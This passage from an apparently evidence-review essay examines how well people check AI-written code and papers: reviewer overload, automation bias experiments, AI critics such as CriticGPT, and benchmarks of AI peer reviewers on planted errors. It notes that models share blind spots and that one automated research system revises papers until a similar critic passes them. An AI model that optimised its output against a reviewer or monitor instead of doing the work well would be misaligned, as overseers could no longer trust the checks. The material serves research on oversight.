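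Detailed review also remained slow. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge. This rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Most of that time was probably spent waiting, so the increase doesn't mean that anyone spent longer reading the code.

Entropic Thoughts proposes a rule of thumb for teams that produce more than about 300 lines per developer per day. The blogger would be tempted to review only the 300 most important lines. The averages from He and colleagues work out at about 370 changed lines per developer per working day before the mandate and 820 in April 2026. Under this rule, the company would have left about a fifth of its code unreviewed before the mandate and nearly two-thirds in April 2026. Choosing the most important lines takes some knowledge of where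 bugs are likely to be.

### Did more bugs get through?

If overloaded reviewers had started missing many more bugs, programmers might have reversed or repaired more of their changes later. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But He and colleagues also found that programmers opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging AI-written code about five percentage points more often than after their other merges.

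That difference could simply mean that programmers were busier at those times. To test this, the researchers used new features as a placebo outcome, since bugs in earlier code shouldn't affect them. Programmers also opened new features about five points more often after merging AI-written code. The increase in fixes exceeded the increase in features by only 0.3 points (p = 0.78), so the researchers found no sign that AI-written code needed unusually many repairs.

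This result is reassuring about AI-written code compared with other code at the same company, but it provides little evidence about the effect of overloading reviewers. The comparison is between AI-written and other pull requests from the same month, when the same overloaded reviewers handled both. If they had started missing more bugs in all code, follow-up fixes could have risen equally after both kinds of pull request, and the placebo test would not have detected the change.

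Counting bug fixes after a merge is also a crude measure. Programmers opened a bug fix within a week of 45.5% of merges, and He and colleagues could not tell which fixes repaired the newly merged code. They counted only fixes by the same programmer within one or two weeks, so they missed later fixes and those made by other programmers.

By contrast, He et al. estimate that AI use at April 2026 levels multiplied the number of bug fixes per developer by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones. AI tools also write more consistent pull request titles, which makes their fixes easier to count, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole increase.

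Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports on studies in which developers using AI released more software but also worked longer hours and fixed problems after the code went live. He et al. found that working time rose modestly, with about one more active day a month and an increase in out-of-hours activity from 7% to 11%. Their company had generous AI budgets and many new repositories, so other companies may have had a harder time.

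Later repairs also can't show what share of the bugs reviewers caught. If reviewers caught few bugs before the mandate, cutting back on human review would have barely changed the number that got through.

### Checking as a source of fatigue

Heavy review loads may also make people review less effectively in the time they have. In *Level Up!*, 28% of respondents agreed that the extra reviewing was affecting their other duties, and one participant reported that developers kept asking, "When do I do my own work?" The researchers conclude that this burden leads to fatigue and to shallow or missed reviews. That is plausible given what developers reported, but the study did not measure how many bugs tired reviewers missed.

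Developers don't automatically spend the time that AI saves on checking. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time. The developers described moving from writing code to supervising it, but the researchers found only a shift in the balance between the two, with no increase in reviewing. Reviewing can take up a larger share of someone's coding time because they write less.

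A laboratory experiment by Fan, Liu and colleagues linked checking to fatigue more directly. According to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's summary of their paper, 60 people worked on three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI to using the same model in three ways: suggestions in the editor, a chat window and structured prompts. They estimated the burden of checking from signs such as failures, rewritten code, pauses and the time before the program first compiled.

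Assistance reduced people's immediate workload, made them faster and improved the correctness of their programs. But stress and fatigue increased from task to task, and the burden of verification statistically accounted for part of the increase. The researchers didn't assign that burden at random, so fatigue could have caused part of it, since tired programmers may pause more and make more mistakes. The experiment took place mostly in a single session, with a small follow-up the next day, so it can't show the effects of reviewing an agent's work for months.

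Fan and colleagues' measure counts pauses as part of the burden, but Dissanayake's participants paused more when they succeeded, perhaps because they were thinking. A tool that removed these pauses might make checking less tiring but also cause people to miss more bugs.

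## Do people check work less strictly because an AI produced it?

A reviewer who approves flawed work may have been unable to recognize the flaw, or may have barely looked because the source seemed reliable. Telling reviewers to look harder may help in the second case, but it won't help someone who doesn't know that two dots in a file path can lead out of a folder.

Most studies of missed flaws can't show whether people checked badly or hardly checked at all. Dissanayake's participants, for example, felt confident about most of the silent defects they missed, but they could have felt that way in either case. To find out whether the source matters, experimenters have to give people identical work and change only who they are told produced it.

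Suppose 60 of 100 reviewers catch a bug when they think a colleague wrote the code, and 45 of another 100 catch it when they think an AI did. Believing that an AI wrote the code then accounts for about 15 of the 55 misses in the second group, since about 60 of those reviewers would have caught the bug in a colleague's code. It doesn't explain the other 40 misses. Those reviewers may lack the knowledge to find the bug or be equally careless with everyone's code.

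### Teachers and a mark that was plainly wrong

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment on this question with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answers to an exercise and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, randomly labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. A checklist showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct. In the harsh version, four parts were correct and the work deserved 8, while in the lenient version only one was correct and it deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the deserved mark.

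| Suggested mark | Average distance, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 22% further from the deserved mark if they thought the suggestion came from an AI (about 14% before adjustment). When the suggested mark was too lenient, believing it came from an AI had no detectable effect, but the estimate is imprecise enough that the effect could be as large as the one for harsh marks.

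The checklist made the error easy to find, so the experiment measures how much teachers deferred to the AI rather than whether they could spot the mistake. But the AI label explains only a small part of the gap between the teachers' marks and the deserved ones. When teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, their final marks were still 1.38 points off on average. Some may have stayed close to the first mark they saw, and others may have disagreed with the researchers about what the work deserved.

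In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people defer more to a harsh AI because "when it's being strict, people read that as competence". After giving their marks, teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities, and Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks.

The researchers explain the harsh result by saying that the AI label raised teachers' view of the grader's ability, but the evidence for this is weak. Teachers who had kept a harsh mark may have rated the grader highly to justify their decision. The explanation is also inconsistent with the researchers' own report that teachers considered colleagues more able than the AI in both versions.

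The effect on harsh marks was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not among older, less educated or less confident teachers. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some intervals overlap. Still, the comparisons give no reason to expect people who know technology well to defer to it less.

The nearest equivalent in software is an AI reviewer's verdict on a code change, where a harsh error would be rejecting a sound change and a lenient error would be approving a flawed one. Teams worry mostly about lenient errors, and the experiment found no sign of extra deference to AI on those. Code reviewers also don't get a checklist that marks each line right or wrong. The experiment shows that professionals can defer to an AI about an error in plain sight, but it doesn't show that they let more bugs through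 when an AI wrote the code.

### Checking an AI's figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers a task that required more searching: checking carbon emission figures against tables from company reports. On each screen, workers saw a figure "according to the AI" and judged whether it was correct. The researchers planted the errors, modelling them on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. Everyone saw the same AI label, so the experiment can't show the label's effect, but it does show how effort and attitudes affect checking.

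Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68%, against 66%), but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra work seems to have made people less ready to object without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. A code reviewer who has to justify every objection or propose a fix might respond the same way.

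At least a week earlier, Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about their attitudes to AI. Those with more negative views caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more of the correct figures.

The sceptics' greater accuracy depends partly on how many errors there were. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%. If only one figure in ten had been wrong, the same person would have scored 10%. Sceptics could therefore lose their advantage in ordinary work where errors are rare.

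The AI's first three figures were all wrong for some participants and all right for others, but this had no clear effect on how they judged the rest. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because people were already trying.

The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of mistyped or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, they caught only 31%. All of these figures carried the same label, so trust in AI doesn't explain the gap well. Many participants probably looked at the figure but didn't know enough to see what was wrong.

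Online workers have little at stake, which may make them more willing to accept suggestions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts do tasks that suited their work. Annotation also differs from code and research review. The annotators had the answer on the screen and took about a minute for each check, while a reviewer of a program or paper often has to work out what to check first.

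### Identical code under different labels

Experiments with code have mostly found that an AI label makes people stricter or makes no difference. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of them. In one, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that 37 students accepted changes less often when the changes were labelled as machine-written, though the effect was small and the machine was an older repair tool. In another, Tang and colleagues (2024) told some of their 28 participants that a language model had written the code they were repairing. Those participants put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures.

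People can't trust or distrust code because of its source unless they know the source. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Tang's participants could not reliably recognise machine-written code without help. In teams that don't label AI-written code, reviewers may therefore treat much of it as they would human-written code.

The experiment by Singh and colleagues (2026) comes closest to measuring detection, because some of the code it used was wrong. They asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision labeled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This suggests they were unable to spot the errors, since complex code is harder to understand, but they may also have been more inclined to accept any suggestion, whoever made it.

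*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. A sentence in the description stated whether the author had used AI to help generate the code. The researchers presented the author as either a junior engineer or a principal engineer, several levels higher, and assigned both labels at random.

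The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. They did rate the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the author was junior, but they commented on it about as often.

Familiarity with AI may explain why the label didn't matter at Microsoft, where 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code. Butler and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company. Reviewers there rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, and almost all of that penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves.

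The Microsoft experiment doesn't show whether the AI label changed how many bugs reviewers found. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues report ratings and numbers of comments, not how many bugs people found. Reviewers could leave the same number of comments while finding fewer bugs. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they had noticed the label. Some clearly had, as 12% of the written feedback on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 3% of the feedback on the rest. The label described a person using AI as a tool, so reviewers might react differently to code that an agent wrote alone.

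### Distrust in surveys and on GitHub

Many reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. If they couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 43.9% said they would typically block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked a similar question about changes that had already passed automatic checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI's version without further explanation and 21 were more willing. The researchers treat such differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned a human explanation.

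Some of this distrust comes from experience. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, quotes a reviewer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". If the person submitting a change hasn't read it, the reviewer has good reason to be more careful than usual.

But people don't always act on their distrust. The security students submitted insecure suggestions anyway. Records of real reviews can show what people did, though not how closely they read. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same GitHub projects.

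| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Visible human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human-only review, as a share of those reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that gave an AI agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part in about the same share of AI-written and human-written pull requests. But the paper's totals imply that when people did comment, they left an average of about 1.4 comments on each AI-written pull request and 2.4 on each human-written one, not counting commands to AI agents and other automated tools.

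That could mean people examined the AI's work less thoroughly, but a command to an agent can also follow a careful check, as when someone finds a bug and tells the agent to fix it. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and they warn against treating their results as proof of weaker oversight.

Another comparison suggests the opposite. LeadDev, a trade publication, describes a study of 3.52 million changes at a large technology company, where AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many review threads that blocked approval and 1.39 times as many comments. Reviewers may have been stricter with AI-generated code, or that code may have had more problems. Neither comparison held the code constant, so neither can show how reviewers would have treated the same code from a person.

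Programmers who use AI tools often say they don't read the output closely. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers. Only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. Another 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away.

About 11% of respondents with up to seven years of programming experience said they read every line thoroughly, compared with about half of those with eight years or more. Respondents who said they read more carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs (rank correlation −0.53). This suggests that careful reading may help, but the same people gave both answers at the same time, and people who think of themselves as careful may also remember fewer mistakes.

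The survey by Latif and colleagues doesn't show that people read code less carefully because an AI wrote it. It includes no comparable figure for code written by coworkers, which reviewers may also skim.

### When is a light check reasonable?

Skimming isn't always a mistake. Ignoring false alarms and other benefits of review, such as learning how the code works, a check is worth making if:

chance of a flaw × chance the check catches it × cost of missing it > cost of the check

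Suppose 2% of a model's changes contain a serious bug, a reviewer would catch 40% of those bugs, and each missed bug creates 50 hours of work. Reviewing a change then saves 24 minutes on average, so a ten-minute review is worthwhile. If a missed bug creates only two hours of work, reviewing a change saves about one minute, and a quick glance is enough.

It can be sensible to check AI-written work less strictly than a colleague's if the AI is more reliable at that kind of task. Otherwise, checking it less strictly is overtrust. A good average record isn't enough to justify less checking, because flaws are more common in some kinds of code than in others.

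The formula also shows why it matters whether a reviewer can see the flaw. If the reviewer would catch only 5% of the serious bugs in the first example, the check saves an average of three minutes, even though each missed bug does just as much harm. Asking that reviewer to be more suspicious would achieve little, so the team would do better to write a test or find someone who knows the relevant part of the system.

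People don't seem to strike this balance well by instinct, and they can trust an AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment also responded too little to an AI's predictions, yet put in less effort when the AI was confident. Putting in less effort makes sense if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Otherwise, people will check least carefully when the AI is confidently wrong.

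## Do reviewers catch more flaws with an AI critic to help them?

An AI critic is a language model that lists problems in a piece of work to help a human reviewer. This approach relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. For example, a reviewer who would never think to put two dots in a file path can test it if the critic suggests it. But the critic can also be wrong, so the reviewer has to check its criticisms as well as the original AI output.

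### Critiques of summaries

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) had people look for flaws in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could copy or edit. People with critiques reported about 50% more flaws. For model-written summaries, they found something to criticise 78% of the time, compared with 54% for people working alone.

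People with AI critiques might have made more complaints because they accepted bad critiques, so the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and checked whether reviewers' critiques covered it. People working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and people with AI critiques found it 45% of the time. The gap is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The summary writers judged 73% of the unaided critiques and 71% of the aided ones valid, so the extra complaints were about as good as the rest.

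Participants had instructions to read only as much of the text as they needed, whereas the model had the whole text, so some of the benefit may have come from the model reading everything. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though people found more serious ones too.

### Fifty minutes per review

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried the same idea on code. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on particular passages of a program. They compared its reviews with those of contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors, who reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

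The researchers used two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. They were supposed to check that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the test harder for critics, but this rule wasn't strictly enforced. The second set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which an earlier reviewer had caught. These natural bugs were less severe on average and easier for people to find, partly because the set excluded any bugs that earlier reviewers had missed.

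CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each review, preferred the models' reviews more than 80% of the time. On the natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's reviews in 63% of comparisons. CriticGPT was trained mostly on planted bugs, so the first test resembled its training. That can't explain the whole result, because ChatGPT had no such training and still did better than the contractors.

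McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' poor performance, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know a particular Python library, and some bugs were very hard to spot. The first reason is surprising because programs in the training data averaged under 400 tokens, or a few dozen lines, so the 50 minutes the contractors spent should have been enough to go through one several times. The researchers think some people could surely outperform the models, but they consider these contractors representative of the experienced people OpenAI was paying to do this work.

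### Catching bugs and inventing them

One of the researchers' examples is the file path task from the 2022 experiment on AI assistants and security. This time ChatGPT's code worked out the full path first, but it still checked only the start of the path, so a folder called /safedir2 would have passed. CriticGPT caught this flaw, but it also flagged that opening files as read-only could create vulnerabilities, which makes little sense. When it reviewed a person's encryption code, it described at least one bug that did not exist.

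Reviews that catch more real flaws also tend to report more false ones, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both. CriticGPT could generate 28 candidate reviews and choose one using a predicted quality score plus a bonus for each passage the review commented on. Raising the bonus produced longer reviews that caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. This resembles lowering a human reviewer's threshold for objecting.

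The best setting for the critic depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a false complaint takes five minutes to dismiss and a missed bug wastes five hours, a reviewer could dismiss 60 false complaints for every real bug caught and lose no time overall. This assumes that the false complaints don't make the reviewer less attentive.

In the test of people working with CriticGPT, each contractor started from a form that already contained its comments. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by people working alone, but no more than CriticGPT's own reviews. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of people working alone. The contractors therefore seem to have mainly removed false complaints and found few bugs that CriticGPT had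 missed.

With that filtering, the teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone did at the same level of coverage, whichever of its settings the researchers tried. But people comparing reviews preferred the teams' reviews to unaided people's 60% of the time, about the same as the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

The critic was least helpful on the hardest code. In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming competition problem worked, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems correctly, and the critic, which got only one attempt, couldn't spot what was wrong with the incorrect solutions.

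### Answers that had already passed as flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT identified a problem, another person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that low.

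The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with, while the 6% has no such filter. The figures therefore don't mean that critiques helped people catch four times as many problems. If the critic flagged 25 out of 100 answers, people would confirm a serious problem in 24% of those, or six answers. Second reviewers would also find six by reading all 100 without help, so the critic would have saved people from reading 75 answers but wouldn't have increased the number of problems found. If it flagged 50 answers, people would confirm problems in 12, twice as many as without the critic.

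People confirmed a serious problem in 24% of the flagged answers, which suggests that they weren't simply agreeing with the critic. The result also confirms that a "flawless" rating from one paid reviewer is weak evidence that an answer is sound.

### Looking where the critic points

A critic might also discourage people from searching for themselves. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) tested this with 29 developers who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs. About 70% were problems that made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were functional defects.

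Developers did reviews under three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. They worked without AI, started from a review by GPT-4, or started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers wrote but presented as the work of an AI.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
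| Problems the developer added (average) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started with a GPT-4 review found no more of the planted problems than developers who started without one, even though the GPT-4 reviews already contained 42% of the problems on average. If they had kept those and found half of the rest themselves, they would have ended up with about 71%.

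There are two possible explanations. GPT-4 may have listed mostly easy problems that developers would have found anyway, or its review may have led them to search less. Both could be true, but the table supports the second, since developers with GPT-4's review added fewer problems of their own and, as a group, commented on fewer parts of the programs. The experiment was also too small to rule out a benefit or harm. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted problem was almost zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about halving the odds to doubling them.

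Developers with GPT-4's review reported more problems in total, but the additional ones were mostly unimportant. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted problems an average of 2.2 and the other problems GPT-4 raised an average of 1.6. GPT-4 also missed a serious bug in which a program used base 8 instead of 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal.

The critic didn't save time either, even when its list was complete, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Reviews with AI help took longer on average, though the differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant.

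These results fit with OpenAI's. In both experiments, people who started from a critic's list of flaws mostly ended up with an edited version of it. This helps if the critic finds more flaws than they would alone, as CriticGPT did, but not if it finds slightly fewer, as GPT-4 did here. A current model would probably help Tufano's developers more, but they would still mostly miss whatever it left out.

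Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments. This should keep their search for flaws independent, but it takes more time, and the researchers didn't test it. Some reviewers might also put less effort into their own review if they knew an AI critic would follow.

### Can current models find errors in papers?

Models have improved greatly since these experiments, and several newer tests have had them review research papers. Xi and colleagues deliberately made their test of planted errors hard by discarding every error that the model could find again after planting it. This removed most of the errors, so their best model's score of 39% can't be compared with scores from tests without such a filter.

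Two tests produced much higher rates. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, the worst system caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best systems caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning.

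Two studies also provide evidence from real peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, which added a clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 submissions. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals.

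| Test | Flaws | Best detection rate | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 planted | 39%, with ten guesses | None |
| Litvak | 100 planted | 71% | None |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 planted | 71% and 81%, by field | None |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 planted, in a separate test | 64% | Opinions about real reviews, but no detection rate |
| Kim and colleagues | Natural | Not measured | Journal reviewers' criticisms of the same papers |

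None of these tests measured how many of the planted errors human reviewers would have found. In earlier trials, medical reviewers typically caught between a quarter and a third of the major errors, but those were different errors in different papers. Scores also depend on how subtle the errors are. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught nearly all of them, and the 71% comes from a harder replacement. Judging whether 71% is good would require testing people on the same papers.

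The tests also didn't show people the AI's comments to see how they would use them. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught an average of seven planted errors in each. A reviewer would have to go through about 51 comments per paper. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak didn't check.

Zubeldia and colleagues did check for false complaints, using copies of the papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. This is a share of complaints, not a false alarm rate, and other models judged most of them. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so reviewers should be especially careful about accepting a critic's claim that an equation is wrong.

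Detailed instructions also helped the AI catch more errors. Claude Opus 4.7, running in a program that let it use tools, caught 29% of the astrophysics errors when the researchers asked it in one sentence to write a referee report, and 61% when they gave it long, detailed instructions. With the short request, it never wrote code to check a calculation, although it could have. A reviewer who gives a chatbot only a short request may therefore get much less help than the best scores suggest.

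### AI reviews next to human ones

In the AAAI-26 survey, which received 5,834 responses, people rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was in identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among reviewers and more senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught.

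Respondents chose whether to answer. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, but they aren't neutral judges of criticism of their own work. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether human reviewers found more flaws with its help. Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. That could mean the AI reviews mostly raised points that didn't matter to the decision, or that reviewers had made up their minds before reading them.

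In a more careful comparison by Kim and colleagues, scientists judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the three AI reviewers. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often important. 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human reviewer's.

The scientists still gave this top verdict to more criticisms from the best human reviewers (544) than from GPT-5.2 (259). An author might prefer the AI to avoid wasted comments, but would have received a larger number of useful ones from the person. The researchers limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms per paper, while people could write as many as they liked. Without the limit, GPT-5.2 might have found more flaws, though perhaps with more filler.

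### When models miss the same things

In Litvak's results, pooling the systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. This partly supports the idea that a team could catch nearly everything by running several critics, if they were cheap and made unrelated mistakes. Running the same model three times didn't find any additional errors.

But even different models miss some of the same errors. Seven of the 100 errors in Litvak's comparison were missed by all 11 systems. If the systems' misses had been unrelated, just five of them (GPT-5.5, one model each from Anthropic and Google, and the two commercial review tools) should together have missed only about two. The models may resemble each other, or some errors may be hard for any reader. In either case, adding another similar model is unlikely to help much.

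Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers repeated each other much more than people did. They compared every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another, and counted a match when both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% for two people. Part of the gap comes from the length of the lists, because longer lists have a lower maximum match rate. The AI lists averaged about four criticisms, and two identical lists of four would match in 4 of 16 pairs (25%). The human lists averaged about nine, and two identical lists of nine would match in 9 of 81 pairs (11%). The AI reviewers therefore came close to their maximum overlap, while people reached only about a quarter of theirs.

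A paper in which several models find no flaws is therefore less likely to be sound than one in which equally able but more varied reviewers find none. The evidence is weaker still if an automated research system has already revised the paper until it passed a similar critic's review, as ScientistTwo does.

A human reviewer can still raise criticisms that AI reviewers miss. In Kim's study, one AI reviewer raised 27% of a typical human reviewer's criticisms, about the same share as a second human did. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, even though they commented on 83% of the parts of the paper that the human did. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer raised, and scientists judged 82% of those correct.

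The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all deletions of something a paper needed. One paper lost its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, as well as its details about preregistration (publishing a study plan before collecting data). Without these, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about this. But medical reviewers also struggled with errors that required them to know what a paper had left out, so it would be worth testing whether people do better than the systems.

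## Do results on planted flaws carry over to natural ones?

Most detection rates for human reviewers come from experiments with planted flaws. A reviewer who catches 30% of planted flaws might catch a larger or smaller share of the natural flaws in ordinary work, for several reasons.

| How the experiment may differ from ordinary work | Effect on the measured detection rate |
|---|---|
| The planted flaws stand out from the text or code around them | Too high |
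| The experimenters chose especially subtle flaws | Too low |
| Participants suspect a trap | Too high |
| Flaws are more common than usual | Probably too high |
| The experimenters planted few omissions | Probably too high |
| Participants don't know the code or have little at stake | Too low |

### Are planted flaws easier to find?

The most direct comparison used AI reviewers. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models judge whether code describing computer hardware met its specifications. Each of 42 designs had one version with a natural bug, mostly from an older model, and one with a planted bug that changed a single operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct versions about equally often in both conditions, so a difference in how readily they objected doesn't explain the gap. Mahmud suggests that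 a changed operator is easy to see, while a model's own bug sits in code generated to look right.

A simulator identified the natural bugs, so the set wasn't limited to bugs that a reader had noticed. But people may not share the models' pattern of misses. Natural flaws can also seem harder to detect than they are if the answer key is wrong. Six of Mahmud's original 120 "bugs" turned out to be quirks of the simulator, and they accounted for half of the apparent misses.

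Automated testing tools also find planted bugs sooner than natural ones, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022). The software that plants the bugs puts them on paths through the program that it can already reach. Experimenters are similarly limited to planting mistakes they can think of.

A planted error in a paper may read oddly. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), researchers used a language model to insert contradictions into papers, then asked people whether 50 of them read naturally. The raters gave lower scores for how well the contradictions fitted the surrounding text, and the researchers warn that genuine errors may be harder to recognise.

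Planted flaws can also be harder to detect than natural ones. This was the case in OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment, where an earlier reviewer had caught all the natural bugs. Most collections of natural flaws have a similar problem, because they include only flaws that someone has found. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) describes 187 bugs that reviewers missed in 173 pull requests, but the researchers knew about them only because someone found them after the merge.

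Suppose a program has 20 bugs, ten of which are known. If a new reviewer catches five of the known bugs and one of the others, the detection rate is 50% for known bugs but 30% for all bugs. Planted flaws may therefore be harder to detect than the known natural flaws, yet easier than natural flaws in general.

Omissions are especially likely to be missing from collections of both planted and natural flaws. A reader can check an altered number against numbers elsewhere, but if a paper never mentions 19 failed experiments, the reader has to think to ask about them. In Litvak's test, all the errors that no AI reviewer caught were omissions.

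### When reviewers expect a trap

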